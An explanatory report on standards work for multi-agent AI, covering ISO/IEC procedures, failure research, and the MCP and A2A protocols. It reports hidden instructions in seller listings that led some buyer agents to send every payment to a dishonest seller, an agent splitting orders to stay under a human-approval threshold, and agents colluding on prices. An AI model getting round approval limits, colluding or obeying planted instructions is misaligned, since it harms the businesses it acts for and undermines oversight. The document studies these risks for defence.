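# How standards bodies are approaching multi-agent and agentic AI systems

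## What is a multi-agent AI system, and what can a standard do for it?

A multi-agent AI system consists of two or more AI agents whose actions affect one another. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions, usually through software tools. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers and buy supplies. Increasingly, agents pass part of their work to other agents or deal with agents that other companies run.

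Standards bodies, the organisations that write shared technical rules for industry, have started to draft documents for multi-agent AI systems. The international bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write many of their computing standards jointly, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. The European bodies are CEN and CENELEC. In the United States, a government agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does much of the work. The groups that maintain the internet's technical rules and several industry consortia work on the engineering side of the same problems.

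### Agents, tools and orchestrators

The international AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), came out a few months before ChatGPT. It defines an AI agent as anything automated that perceives its surroundings, reacts to them and acts in pursuit of goals, and oneM2M's *Agentic AI* repeats this definition. The definition is so broad that a thermostat arguably qualifies. It doesn't mention that in current agents the AI model itself decides which steps to take and may take steps that no programmer listed in advance, which makes these agents hard to write rules for.

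A tool is software that an agent can call to look something up or change something. Examples include a product database, a mailbox and a bank's payment interface. Agents need tools because a model alone has only what it learned in training. oneM2M, a partnership that writes specifications for connected devices, points out that a model has no direct access to live information or sensor readings. Tools also make mistakes more serious, because an agent that misreads a price can send money based on the error, where a chatbot would only give a wrong answer.

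Orchestration means dividing a task among agents, passing work between them and combining the results. The agent or program that does this is called the orchestrator. If the orchestrator is an ordinary script, a tester can read it and list every route the work might take. An AI agent acting as the orchestrator can route the work differently from one run to the next.

A company that runs all the agents in a system can choose the models, record every message and switch the whole system off. No one has that control when agents from different companies interact. Each company sees only its own agent and the messages that arrive from outside, and the other side may want the opposite outcome. A company can set internal policy for how its own agents treat one another, but when its agents deal with another company's, both sides need rules they accepted beforehand.

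### Two hundred laptops

Suppose a manager at a company tells an AI purchasing agent to buy 200 laptops for at most $240,000. The purchasing agent asks a quote-gathering agent to find offers, and that agent contacts a supplier and negotiates with the supplier's sales agent. The purchasing agent then picks an offer and tells a payment agent, which can draw on the company's bank account, to pay.

The purchasing agent is the orchestrator here. It decides what information to pass on with each assignment. Telling the quote-gathering agent about the $240,000 ceiling can keep it from wasting time on offers that are too expensive, but that agent may then reveal the figure to the seller. The orchestrator also decides when to go back to the manager and what to do if a supplier withdraws an offer halfway through.

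Communication is hardest between the quote-gathering agent and the sales agent, because different companies built them. They need a common message format and a shared understanding of terms, such as whether "$1,200" includes delivery and what "agreed" means. The supplier also needs to know whether the quote-gathering agent may commit the buyer to a purchase of nearly a quarter of a million dollars. To find out, the supplier would have to trace the delegation chain, the sequence of people and agents through which authority for an action has passed. In this negotiation, the chain runs from the manager through the purchasing agent to the quote-gathering agent.

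Group failure is a harmful result of interaction among agents that testing each agent alone would not reveal. The literature often calls it emergent. Suppose the sales agent quotes $1,200 per laptop before 8% sales tax. The quote-gathering agent reasonably compares suppliers on their pre-tax prices and reports the lowest. The purchasing agent multiplies by 200, gets exactly $240,000 and approves. The payment agent checks that the invoice shows the approved supplier, goods and unit price, and pays the total of $259,200. The company has overspent by $19,200. If the purchasing agent's designers assumed that prices would include tax, they will have tested it on such prices and it will have passed, even though it arguably should have asked about tax.

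A standard could prevent this by defining a message format with a separate field for tax, by requiring every assignment, down to the payment agent's, to include the spending limit, or by describing a test in which all four agents run together. In practice these would be separate documents, probably from separate organisations.

### What people call a standard

Almost no standard is binding by itself. A company can legally ignore an ISO standard unless a law or contract refers to it. Standards writers still separate normative text, which sets the requirements a product or organisation must meet before anyone can claim it conforms, from informative text, which only explains.

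The tax field would belong in a *technical specification*, a document that sets requirements for a product or for how products connect. Engineers write these in ISO and IEC working groups, internet standards bodies and consortia, and companies follow them because their software has to work with other companies' software. ISO and IEC also use "Technical Specification" (TS) more narrowly, for a document that a committee publishes while its subject is still developing.

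A *vocabulary* defines terms. ISO/IEC (2022) offer one, ISO/IEC 22989, for use in developing other standards and in communication among interested parties. Its influence is therefore indirect. For example, a later standard that borrows its definition of "AI agent" also takes on the breadth of that definition.

A *management system standard* applies to an organisation. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known one for AI, covers an organisation's processes for developing or using AI. Committees of ISO and IEC write such standards, independent auditors issue certificates, and companies seek the certificates largely because customers ask for them. An auditor would check whether the laptop buyer has a procedure for assessing the risks of its agents, but the certificate would not show that the payment agent stops at $240,000.

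A *test method* describes a measurement in enough detail for two laboratories to get comparable results. Specialists write it, and it gains force when a contract or regulation names it. The new proposals that ISO (2026) listed in July include a method for determining the gold content of jewellery. Unlike a measurement of gold content, a measurement of the purchasing agent's behaviour can depend on the other three agents, so a test method would have to fix how they behave as well as the task and the tools.

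*Harmonised standards* are European standards that CEN, CENELEC or their telecommunications counterpart ETSI write at the request of the European Commission. They are voluntary, but once the EU's Official Journal cites one, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duty. This gives companies a strong reason to follow it, because otherwise they have to prove compliance some other way.

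Governments also publish *voluntary guidance*. NIST is preparing control overlays for AI, each of which selects and adapts controls from SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, for one kind of system. Private companies may ignore the overlays, though federal security rules require US agencies to use the catalogue itself. NIST started from the catalogue because, according to its *COSAiS Use Cases*, many organisations already apply these controls and have procedures for assessing whether they work. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists single-agent and multi-agent systems as separate use cases. DHInsights' summary of the original plan describes the multi-agent case as agents that coordinate on a complex workflow. This description fits the buyer's three agents well, but is a poorer fit for the supplier's sales agent, which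 negotiates for a higher price.

An executive order of September 29, 2026 directs US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in documents other than statutes. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) explains that the new term currently covers the same technologies and that nobody has to rewrite older documents. To follow the order, NIST's overlay project changed its short name from COSAiS to COSIS on October 20. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that federal websites still mix the old and new terms.

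A *consortium specification*, finally, comes from a group of companies or other organisations that agree on a common design without waiting for national delegations to vote. Others follow it because it is widely used. If most suppliers' sales agents accept only one message format, a buyer whose agent uses another gets no quotes from them. Most message formats that agents use today began in single companies or consortia, so by the time formal bodies take up a question, companies have often partly settled it by choosing a format.

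### From proposal to publication at ISO and IEC

Standards bodies follow different procedures, but AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* describes six stages that all of them share in some form. The first is a proposal, which has to pass an acceptance check, for instance on whether the market needs the standard. At ISO and IEC, national standards bodies vote, with one body for each country. Those that take on a duty to participate in a committee are called its P-members. Companies take part mainly through experts their national body nominates. SC 42, a subcommittee of ISO and IEC's joint technical committee JTC 1, is responsible for AI standards.

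The rules are in the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*, which now gives both organisations a single set of procedures for the first time (ISO/IEC, 2026). The table lists the stages with the two-digit codes that ISO uses in its project lists.

| Stage and code | Document | What happens | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (00), optional | Preliminary work item (PWI) | The committee studies a subject that may be too immature for target dates | A proposal within 24 months, or the item lapses |
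| Proposal (10) | New work item proposal (NP) | P-members vote for 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens the period | Two-thirds of P-members voting, and experts from at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size |
| Preparatory (20) | Working draft (WD) | A working group of experts writes the text | Consensus on the draft |
| Committee (30) | Committee draft (CD) | National bodies comment for 8 to 16 weeks | Consensus among P-members, in the chair's judgement |
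| Enquiry (40) | Draft International Standard (DIS); at IEC, committee draft for vote (CDV) | All national bodies vote for 12 weeks | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and at most a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval (50) | Final draft (FDIS) | National bodies vote for 6 weeks on a text that they can no longer change technically | The same majorities as at enquiry |
| Publication (60) | International Standard | The central office corrects errors and publishes within 6 weeks | None |

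In standards work, consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity. The committee's leadership decides whether opposition is sustained and must try in good faith to resolve it. If that fails, the committee may go ahead, though objectors can appeal.

The chair can omit the committee stage, and a DIS that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. A project that goes through every stage once spends at least 38 weeks in voting and comment periods at their default lengths, not including the time to write the text and answer comments.

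ISO usually allows a project 36 months. Most proposals on its July list are on that track, with a minority on 24 or 18 months. Three years is also listed as the default in an old ISO planning sheet, with two years as the accelerated option. Under the 2026 rules, time is counted from when an accepted proposal enters the committee's work programme. The central office automatically cancels a project that has not reached the enquiry stage by month 30 or the approval stage by month 36, although an International Standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. Without an extension, a project that entered the programme in December 2026 would have until June 2029 to reach enquiry and until December 2029 to reach approval. The final ballot and publication could take it into 2030. Committees must also cancel a project, or turn it into another kind of document, if it would come so late that the market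 settles on a different solution.

A committee that needs to publish quickly can choose a document with a simpler approval process. A Technical Specification needs no enquiry vote, only a working draft and a two-thirds majority in one eight-week ballot. A Publicly Available Specification (PAS), intended for urgent market needs, passes by simple majority, but the committee must convert or withdraw it within six years. A committee can also adopt an outside organisation's published document as a PAS, so a consortium's message format could enter the ISO and IEC catalogue without the committee redrafting it. A Technical Report (TR) also passes by simple majority, but it cannot contain requirements or recommendations, so the supplier in the laptop example could not ask the buyer's agent to conform to one.

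## How do groups of agents fail?

Suppose the laptop purchase involves ten handoffs, points at which one agent passes work or information to another, and each handoff goes right 95% of the time. If an error at one handoff doesn't affect the chance of an error at another, the chance that all ten go right is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. Roughly four purchases in ten would go wrong somewhere, even though each handoff would score 95% if tested alone.

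In practice, mistakes often share a cause. Suppose all the agents run on the same model, and half of each handoff's 5% error rate comes from a weakness in that model. Whenever a purchase triggers the weakness, all ten handoffs fail together. The purchase now succeeds about 75% of the time, because the same number of mistakes is concentrated in fewer purchases.

Shared causes of error make agents less reliable at catching one another's mistakes. Suppose three agents inspect the supplier's invoice, and each overlooks an overcharge 5% of the time. All three will miss the same overcharge about once in 8,000 cases if their oversights are independent, but about once in 40 if half of the oversights come from a shared weakness.

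Checking for errors at each handoff can help a great deal. A checker that catches and repairs 80% of them cuts the error rate at each handoff from 5% to 1%, and the purchase succeeds about 90% of the time. With a checker that catches only half, the figure is 78%. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) states a similar theorem for agents that work in parallel under a central hub. It assumes that the agents' errors are independent and the hub catches a constant share of them. Neither assumption is safe if the hub runs on the same model as the agents it checks, because it will tend to miss the same errors they make.

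### Errors that spread

In the simplest group failure, one agent makes a mistake and the others act on it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Gradient Institute in Australia, gives an invented example. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K. A procurement agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent books overtime at the factory, and a logistics agent reserves trucks. A human colleague might have questioned the number, but agents built on language models typically accept what another agent passes them.

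*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case from forecasting experiments in which agents worked in sequence on a probability estimate. The later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence, and the system produced a confident estimate based on little evidence.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much groups of agents amplify errors. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, alone and in four kinds of group, for a total of 260 combinations. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and computing budget. In "independent" groups, the agents worked in isolation and a final step only joined their outputs. In "centralised" groups, an orchestrator assigned the work and reviewed the results. The independent groups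 amplified errors 17.2 times and the centralised groups 4.4 times.

The 17.2 ratio for independent groups is an estimate, based on the text the agents produced, of how much extra work coordination errors caused. It doesn't mean that these groups failed 17 times as often as single agents, which would be impossible because single agents already failed on more than half of the tasks. Independent groups failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often. Single agents completed 46.6% of tasks on average, centralised groups 46.3% and independent groups 37.0%. In an analysis that controlled for other features of coordination, such as efficiency and overhead, error amplification had no statistically significant effect on success. Agents in an independent group also don't exchange messages, so the ratio doesn't measure how errors spread along a chain like the buyer's. The study does provide evidence that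 groups in which nobody compares the answers tend to do worse than groups with a reviewer, but centralised groups, which have one, took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent.

### Messages that mean two things

Two agents can misunderstand each other when they use the same word differently, even if each is right by its own definition. In another of Reid and colleagues' invented examples, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is no longer about to fail. The agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally, which overloads the substation. The word "agreed" could cause a similar problem in the laptop purchase if the sales agent means a binding order and the quote-gathering agent means a price worth reporting.

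Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI drivers trained on different conventions could clear a path for an emergency vehicle, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules, under which drivers pull to the right, and another on Indian conventions that had them pull to the left. The trained copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Each trained copy had learned its own rules correctly, so testing either one alone would have found nothing wrong. However, the researchers created the conflict deliberately, and a single message about which convention each car followed might have resolved it.

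More channels between agents also create more chances for confusion. Kim and colleagues found that the rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, was 1.8% in centralised groups and 12.4% in hybrid groups, where agents reported to an orchestrator and also talked among themselves.

### Agreement without evidence

When three agents approve an invoice, their agreement may be weak evidence that the invoice is correct. The agents may share a model and therefore its blind spots, so they could all make the same mistake without communicating. Reid and colleagues call this monoculture collapse. Using different models helps with it. Another possibility is what they call conformity bias, where one agent confidently states a wrong answer and the others adopt it. Having the agents commit to an answer before they see the others' helps with this problem.

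*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports the year's most detailed experiment on how groups of agents fail. The researchers had groups of agents debate questions in medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other fields over several rounds. Of 7,300 debates, 3,543 ended in a wrong answer, and the researchers analysed the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round. Language models did most of the labelling. Three people also labelled each of 200 sampled debates, and the models' labels matched their agreed verdicts well.

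In 94.9% of the failed debates, the group did not recover from an error or take up a correction. Many failures appeared in the second round, when the agents first saw one another's answers. To find out which errors mattered, the researchers also examined 500 debates that ended correctly, using labels assigned without knowledge of the outcome. Of these, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both successful and failed debates. But the agents settled on an answer too early in 71% of failed debates, compared with 20% of successful ones, and stuck to a wrong framing of the question in 60% of failed debates, compared with 8% of successful ones.

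This complicates the handoff arithmetic, which treats every uncorrected error as fatal. A group can make many mistakes and still succeed if it corrects them, so each agent's error rate may matter less than how well the group corrects errors.

Going from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures, and the larger groups more often suppressed a correct minority answer. Groups whose agents all used the same model communicated more smoothly than mixed groups but had more trouble recovering from errors. Letting agents look things up helped by far the most, cutting the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. For the laptop buyer, an agent that reads the supplier's terms is probably more useful than several that debate what the terms might be.

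### Conflict, collusion and markets

Agents with different goals can harm each other without any misunderstanding, even inside one company. Reid and colleagues imagine an inventory agent designed to keep shelves full and a finance agent designed to limit the money tied up in stock. The finance agent requires human approval for orders above $10,000, so the inventory agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both do well on their own targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts.

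Conflicting goals are normal between companies. Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" broadly, for any outcome in which agents with differing goals miss a result that would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. One example is a failed negotiation over laptops in which both sides would have gained from a deal. Another is overuse of a shared resource. A 2024 benchmark called GovSim tested this with 15 language models, using simulated agents that shared a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even with the most advanced models, the resource survived in only 54% of cases.

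Collusion is cooperation that the people affected by it don't want. If the sales agents of several suppliers learned, without being told to, not to undercut one another, the buyer would pay more, yet each agent might look competent when tested alone. Hammond and colleagues point to German petrol stations, many of which adopted automatic pricing programs from 2017. Researchers found that profit margins in markets with two competitors rose by 28%. Higher margins alone don't prove collusion, and existing law may not cover programs that arrive at high prices without communicating.

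*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built to look for problems like these. Each customer had an agent that searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for an order. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The customers wanted Mexican food or building work, and all the data was synthetic. The researchers scored each purchase by its value to the customer minus the price, and repeated every experiment five times.

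When the search tool returned only the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible result for customers. With realistic search, increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 lowered customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

The agents also strongly favoured whichever business made the first offer. Depending on the model and market, they accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and the third hardly ever, which gave fast businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage. If the buyer's agent behaved this way, a supplier could win the laptop order with a faster sales agent instead of a lower price, so suppliers would have reason to invest in speed.

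When the researchers varied the order of three identical businesses in a list of search results, the strongest models chose almost evenly among them. The bias appeared only when offers arrived one after another, so the simpler search-results test would have missed it. The bias meets the definition of group failure, although a tester could probably reproduce it with a single buying agent and a few scripted sellers that reply at different times.

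### A compromised agent

Attackers can exploit the trust between agents. The quote-gathering agent reads text written by outsiders, so a dishonest supplier could plant instructions in it. If the agent follows them, its report to the purchasing agent will look like any other. The payment agent may then send money because of text it has never seen. Hammond and colleagues include a case in which an attack spread through a network of agents, and industry threat lists describe such attacks in more detail.

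Bansal and colleagues tested the first step, in which a dishonest seller tries to influence a buyer's agent. Some sellers invented awards or customer reviews, some spread scare stories about competitors, and some hid instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models were vulnerable to several tactics, and hidden instructions often led them to send every payment to the dishonest seller. The experiment shows that the risk to a group depends heavily on its weakest model. A buyer can't choose the model that a supplier uses. The experiment leaves open how far such an attack would spread once one agent had fallen for it.

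### Two classifications

The reports from the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Gradient Institute both try to list what can go wrong, but they sort it differently. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's report, Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal can fail through *miscoordination*, agents with different goals through *conflict*, and agents that ought to compete through *collusion*. The report also lists seven risk factors that can produce any of the three, such as private information, feedback loops and the difficulty of making a believable promise. It covers agents with any number of owners and leaves out risks that a single AI system would pose in much the same way.

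Reid and colleagues list six failure mechanisms and consider only agents that one organisation controls. They exclude hostile agents and open markets, and concentrate on agents that are unreliable rather than deceptive. They don't estimate how severe each failure would be, because that depends on where a company uses the agents.

| Mechanism | Cooperative AI Foundation | Gradient Institute |
|---|---|---|
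| Errors passed on | Risk factor: network effects | Cascading reliability failures |
| Miscommunication | Miscoordination; risk factor: information asymmetries | Inter-agent communication failures; deficient theory of mind (wrong assumptions about what another agent knows or will do) |
| Shared model | Risk factor: network effects | Monoculture collapse |
| Giving way to other agents | No entry of its own | Conformity bias |
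| Clashing goals | Conflict | Mixed motive dynamics |
| Unwanted cooperation | Collusion | Part of mixed motive dynamics |
| Compromised agent | Risk factor: multi-agent security | Outside the six; a related risk |

The Gradient Institute's scope covers the buyer's three agents but not the supplier's sales agent, so a standard that used only the six mechanisms would leave out the negotiation. The entries also overlap. The $19,200 overspend on the laptops began as a misunderstanding about tax and became a cascade when the purchasing and payment agents acted on it. Two investigators could reasonably file it under different headings, which would make incident reports hard to compare between companies.

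### Is it just bad design?

A sceptic could say that most of these failures are ordinary software faults, or weaknesses of models that few people still use. The best evidence on the first point is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, developed from 150 traces, the step-by-step records of what agents wrote and did. It has 14 kinds of failure in three categories:

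- *System design* covers faults in how a system is set up and run, including agents that repeat steps they have already finished.
- *Inter-agent misalignment* includes ignoring another agent's input and failing to ask when an instruction is unclear.
- *Task verification* includes stopping too early and approving a wrong result.

Three people independently labelled 15 traces and reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The published dataset has more than 1,600 traces from seven software frameworks, and the researchers developed an AI judge to avoid labelling every trace by hand.

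Inter-agent misalignment accounts for about 32% of the failures. The rest fall into categories that could also affect a single agent, which supports the sceptic's view. *MASLab* (2025) also supports it. The paper examined the errors of the AgentVerse framework running on a small 2024 model. Depending on the test, between 22% and 57% of the failures occurred because the model didn't produce its output in the required format. A stricter interface or a newer model would probably prevent most of these.

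The labels are less firm than the 0.88 indicates. An earlier version of the study, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, had 18 kinds of failure in four categories. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) applied categories derived from MAST to other traces, and its three independent annotators reached a kappa of only 0.62 on the main category, even after training on examples. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that AI judges can also disagree about the cause of the same failure. A label may not identify a cause at all. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), 71% of successful runs with Gemini 3 Flash contained repeated steps, compared with 59% of failed runs.

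Comparisons with single agents are a better test of the sceptical view. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, calls for strong baselines, equal computing budgets and experiments that remove parts of the collaboration to see what changes. Kim and colleagues met the first two conditions. Across all their tasks, groups did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but results varied widely. Centralised groups did 80.8% better on financial analysis, where agents could examine different sources in parallel. On a planning game in which each step depended on the last, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse. Those losses came largely from the design mistake of splitting up work that one agent could have done alone.

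The age of the models matters too. Kim and colleagues' strongest models were from 2025, and Pitre and colleagues used open-weight models, several of them small. Current models would probably misread fewer charts and break fewer formatting rules. Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks, so better models may give companies less reason to build groups of agents.

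Only a company that controls every agent can use that solution. The buyer could replace its three agents with one, but it would still have to deal with the supplier's. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as models improve, but conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents are better at pursuing goals that clash with other people's. The sceptic is probably right about much of what researchers have counted so far, but the argument is weaker for agents with different owners, which most of these studies left out. Even where the sceptic is right, a standard could be useful, as with the missing tax field.

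### Failures outside the laboratory

Most of this evidence comes from experiments and simulations, and the Gradient Institute's examples are invented. The German petrol prices come from actual use, as does the Flash Crash of 2010, which Hammond and colleagues also discuss. In that crash, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another. Both cases involved specialised programs with a narrow range of actions. They show that automated systems can affect one another on a large scale, but provide little evidence of how often agents built on language models will do so.

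*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes failures among such agents in a deployment with more than 100,000 agent interactions. In a typical case, a system had run for weeks without changes when one agent failed to pass on information that the next one needed. No error message appeared, and the task finished with a slightly worse result. The operator noticed three cycles later, after the error had spread. The authors, describing their own system, write that the pattern recurred with "alarming regularity", which is hard to compare with a failure rate from an experiment. If failures like this are common, companies will miss many of them unless they record what passes between agents and check it afterwards.

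## How do agents communicate, and who sets the protocols?

Agent protocols are shared rules for how agents exchange messages with tools or other agents. Two are widely used. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, connects agents to one another. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit for shared software projects, now hosts both. In the laptop purchase, the payment agent could reach the bank through MCP, and the quote-gathering agent could deal with the supplier's sales agent through A2A.

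### Paying through MCP

In MCP, a *server* is a program that offers tools, such as the bank's payment interface. The *host* is the application that runs the agent, and it starts a separate connecting program, called a *client*, for each server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the host controls permissions and keeps the full conversation, while each server receives only the information it needs. The bank's server would therefore receive the payment amount of $259,200 but not the manager's limit of $240,000, unless the host sent it.

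Under the current version, dated July 28, 2026, a payment takes up to four steps:

1. The client can ask the server which protocol versions and features it supports.
2. The client requests a list of tools. For each one, the server returns a name, a description and a schema, which defines the inputs that the tool accepts. The bank's payment tool might accept an account number and an amount.
3. The model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs, and the client sends the call.
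4. The server returns a result. If it needs something first, such as confirmation of a large payment, it returns a question instead, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) separates two kinds of error. A *protocol error* means the request had the wrong form or named a tool that doesn't exist, and models can rarely fix these. A *tool execution error* means the tool received the call but couldn't carry it out, for example because a date was in the past. Clients should show execution errors to the model so it can correct its inputs and try again. This works well for a wrong date but is riskier when the error reveals a limit. If an agent learns that the bank blocks payments above $250,000, it might split the payment in two, much as the inventory agent in the Gradient Institute's example split its orders.

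The MCP specification distinguishes requirements (MUST) from recommendations (SHOULD). It requires servers to check their inputs and limit how often clients call a tool, but only recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. A payment agent that never consults anyone can therefore still conform to MCP.

The July version also made MCP stateless, so each request carries everything the server needs to interpret it. Earlier versions let a server keep a session for each connected client. Now a shop that keeps a basket for a buyer has to give the basket an ID, and the model has to include that ID in later calls. The maintainers' release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) says this works better than hidden session data because the model can see the ID. The change also lets any of a company's computers answer any request, which makes large services easier to run.

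Model Context Protocol (2026) lists a less prominent change that matters more for payments. If the connection breaks before the result arrives, the client has to send the call again as a new request. The bank may already have paid by then, and it could pay again unless its server recognises the second call as a duplicate.

### Getting a quote through A2A

A buyer knows much less about another company's agent than about a tool, which has a fixed list of inputs. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* assumes that agents work together without revealing their memory, plans or tools. A buyer's agent sees what a sales agent offers to do, the messages the sales agent sends and the progress of the work.

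To learn what the sales agent offers, the quote-gathering agent downloads its *agent card*, a file that the supplier publishes at a standard address on its website. The card gives the agent's name, instructions for connecting and logging in, and a list of skills. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* describes a skill as something the agent "is likely to succeed at", so the list doesn't guarantee that the agent will succeed. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) compares the examples in a card to product copy, because another agent may read them when it decides where to send work. The supplier can show logged-in clients more detail, such as extra skills.

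The two agents then need to share a protocol version and a connection method. The card lists the supplier's connection methods in order of preference, each with a protocol version, and the buyer's agent takes the first one it supports. The buyer's agent has to state its version with every request; otherwise, the supplier's software will treat the request as version 0.3, from 2025. A supplier can also require an *extension*, an added set of rules that might define how to state a price. The project's Go software, documented on pkg.go.dev, has a specific error for clients that don't support a required extension.

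The quote-gathering agent can now send a message asking for 200 laptops. The sales agent may answer at once or create a *task* with an ID that both agents use to track the work. Version 1.0 has eight task states, plus an "unspecified" placeholder.

| State | Type | Example from the laptop purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | Active | The sales agent has received the request |
| Working | Active | The sales agent is checking stock |
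| Input required | Paused | The sales agent needs a delivery address |
| Authentication required | Paused | The buyer must log in to get its contract prices |
| Completed | Final | The sales agent has returned a quote |
| Failed | Final | The supplier's stock system has broken down |
| Canceled | Final | The buyer has withdrawn its request |
| Rejected | Final | The sales agent has decided not to quote |

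Google Cloud's *REST Resource* allows an agent to reject a task it has already started if it determines that it can't or won't continue.

The buyer's agent can check the task from time to time, keep a connection open for updates, or give the supplier a web address to notify. The specification is inconsistent about when the sales agent must respond to the original message. One passage requires an immediate response, but another requires the agent to wait by default until the task ends or pauses. Ghumare describes waiting as the default and suspects it causes many of the timeouts developers see on long jobs.

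The finished quote arrives as an *artifact*, A2A's name for the output of a task. It can contain text, a file, a link or structured data. To bargain after the task is complete, the buyer has to start a new task, because a message to a finished task produces an error. A shared context ID can link the two tasks.

The A2A protocol largely leaves it to developers to handle duplicate messages. An agent may use message IDs to recognise a repeated message, but it doesn't have to. If a buyer's connection drops while it is ordering laptops and it resends the order, it could therefore receive twice as many as it wanted. The buyer can ask to cancel the duplicate order, but the supplier may be unable to do so.

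The two protocols overlap. An optional Model Context Protocol (MCP) extension for long jobs has task states such as "working", "input required" and "completed", so a supplier could offer its sales agent as an MCP tool. But the extension has no state for a refusal, and it spells "cancelled" with two l's where A2A uses one, so software connecting the two has to translate between their task states.

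### Valid messages and a wrong purchase

Every message in the $19,200 overspend could be valid under both protocols. The sales agent can put "unit price: 1200" in its artifact because A2A accepts any structured data and has no tax field. The quote-gathering agent can pass on that number correctly. The bank's payment tool will accept $259,200 because the amount is a number, as its schema requires.

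In A2A, "completed" means that the task finished successfully, but the companies may disagree about what the task was. The buyer may believe that the supplier has completed a quote, while the supplier's software has completed a sale.

Strict formats do prevent some failures, such as the formatting errors that *MASLab* counted. In MCP, a tool can come with a schema for its results, which the server must follow and the client should check. If the supplier offered price lookup as an MCP tool and its schema required a tax field, the server would have to return one. But a schema check can't detect an incorrect tax amount, or three agents settling on an answer too early.

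Valid messages don't prevent conflict or collusion either. The sales agents of competing suppliers could use A2A to exchange their planned prices, and each message would conform. Telephone standards don't prevent price-fixing, and there is a good argument for keeping A2A small too and leaving the rules of commerce to other documents, but somebody has to write those documents. An overview from the Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that hosts both protocols, lists four protocols that cover different parts of an agent's purchase, from discovery to payment and delivery. If every supplier also adds its own extension for prices, buyers will again need custom software for each supplier, which A2A's developers set out to avoid.

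### An earlier attempt to standardise meaning

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), which began work in 1996, tried to standardise what messages meant. It drew on speech act theory, the philosophical study of how people use words to do things such as promise or give orders. Every message in FIPA's agent communication language had to include the type of act it performed. The final list had 22 acts, including "request", "inform", "propose" and "refuse". Other fields could set a deadline for replies and identify an *ontology*, a shared vocabulary defining the terms in the message.

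FIPA defined each act in formal logic. Agent *i* could inform agent *j* of a statement φ only if this condition held:

B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i (Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)

B_i φ means that *i* believes φ. Bif_j φ means that *j* already believes φ true or believes it false, and Uif_j φ means that *j* leans one way without being certain. The sender had to believe φ and not believe that the receiver already had a view on it. The intended effect was B_j φ, that the receiver would come to believe φ.

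FIPA also standardised whole conversations. Under its version of the contract net protocol, the laptop buyer would send suppliers a call for proposals with a deadline. Each supplier would propose terms or refuse, and the buyer would accept one proposal and reject the others. The chosen supplier would then do the work and report the result or a failure. Suppliers would send their prices in "propose" messages and the buyer would place a binding order with "accept-proposal", so nobody would have to guess what "agreed" meant. The deadline could also reduce the advantage that fast sellers had in the Magentic Marketplace experiments, if the buyer's agent waited for all the offers before comparing them.

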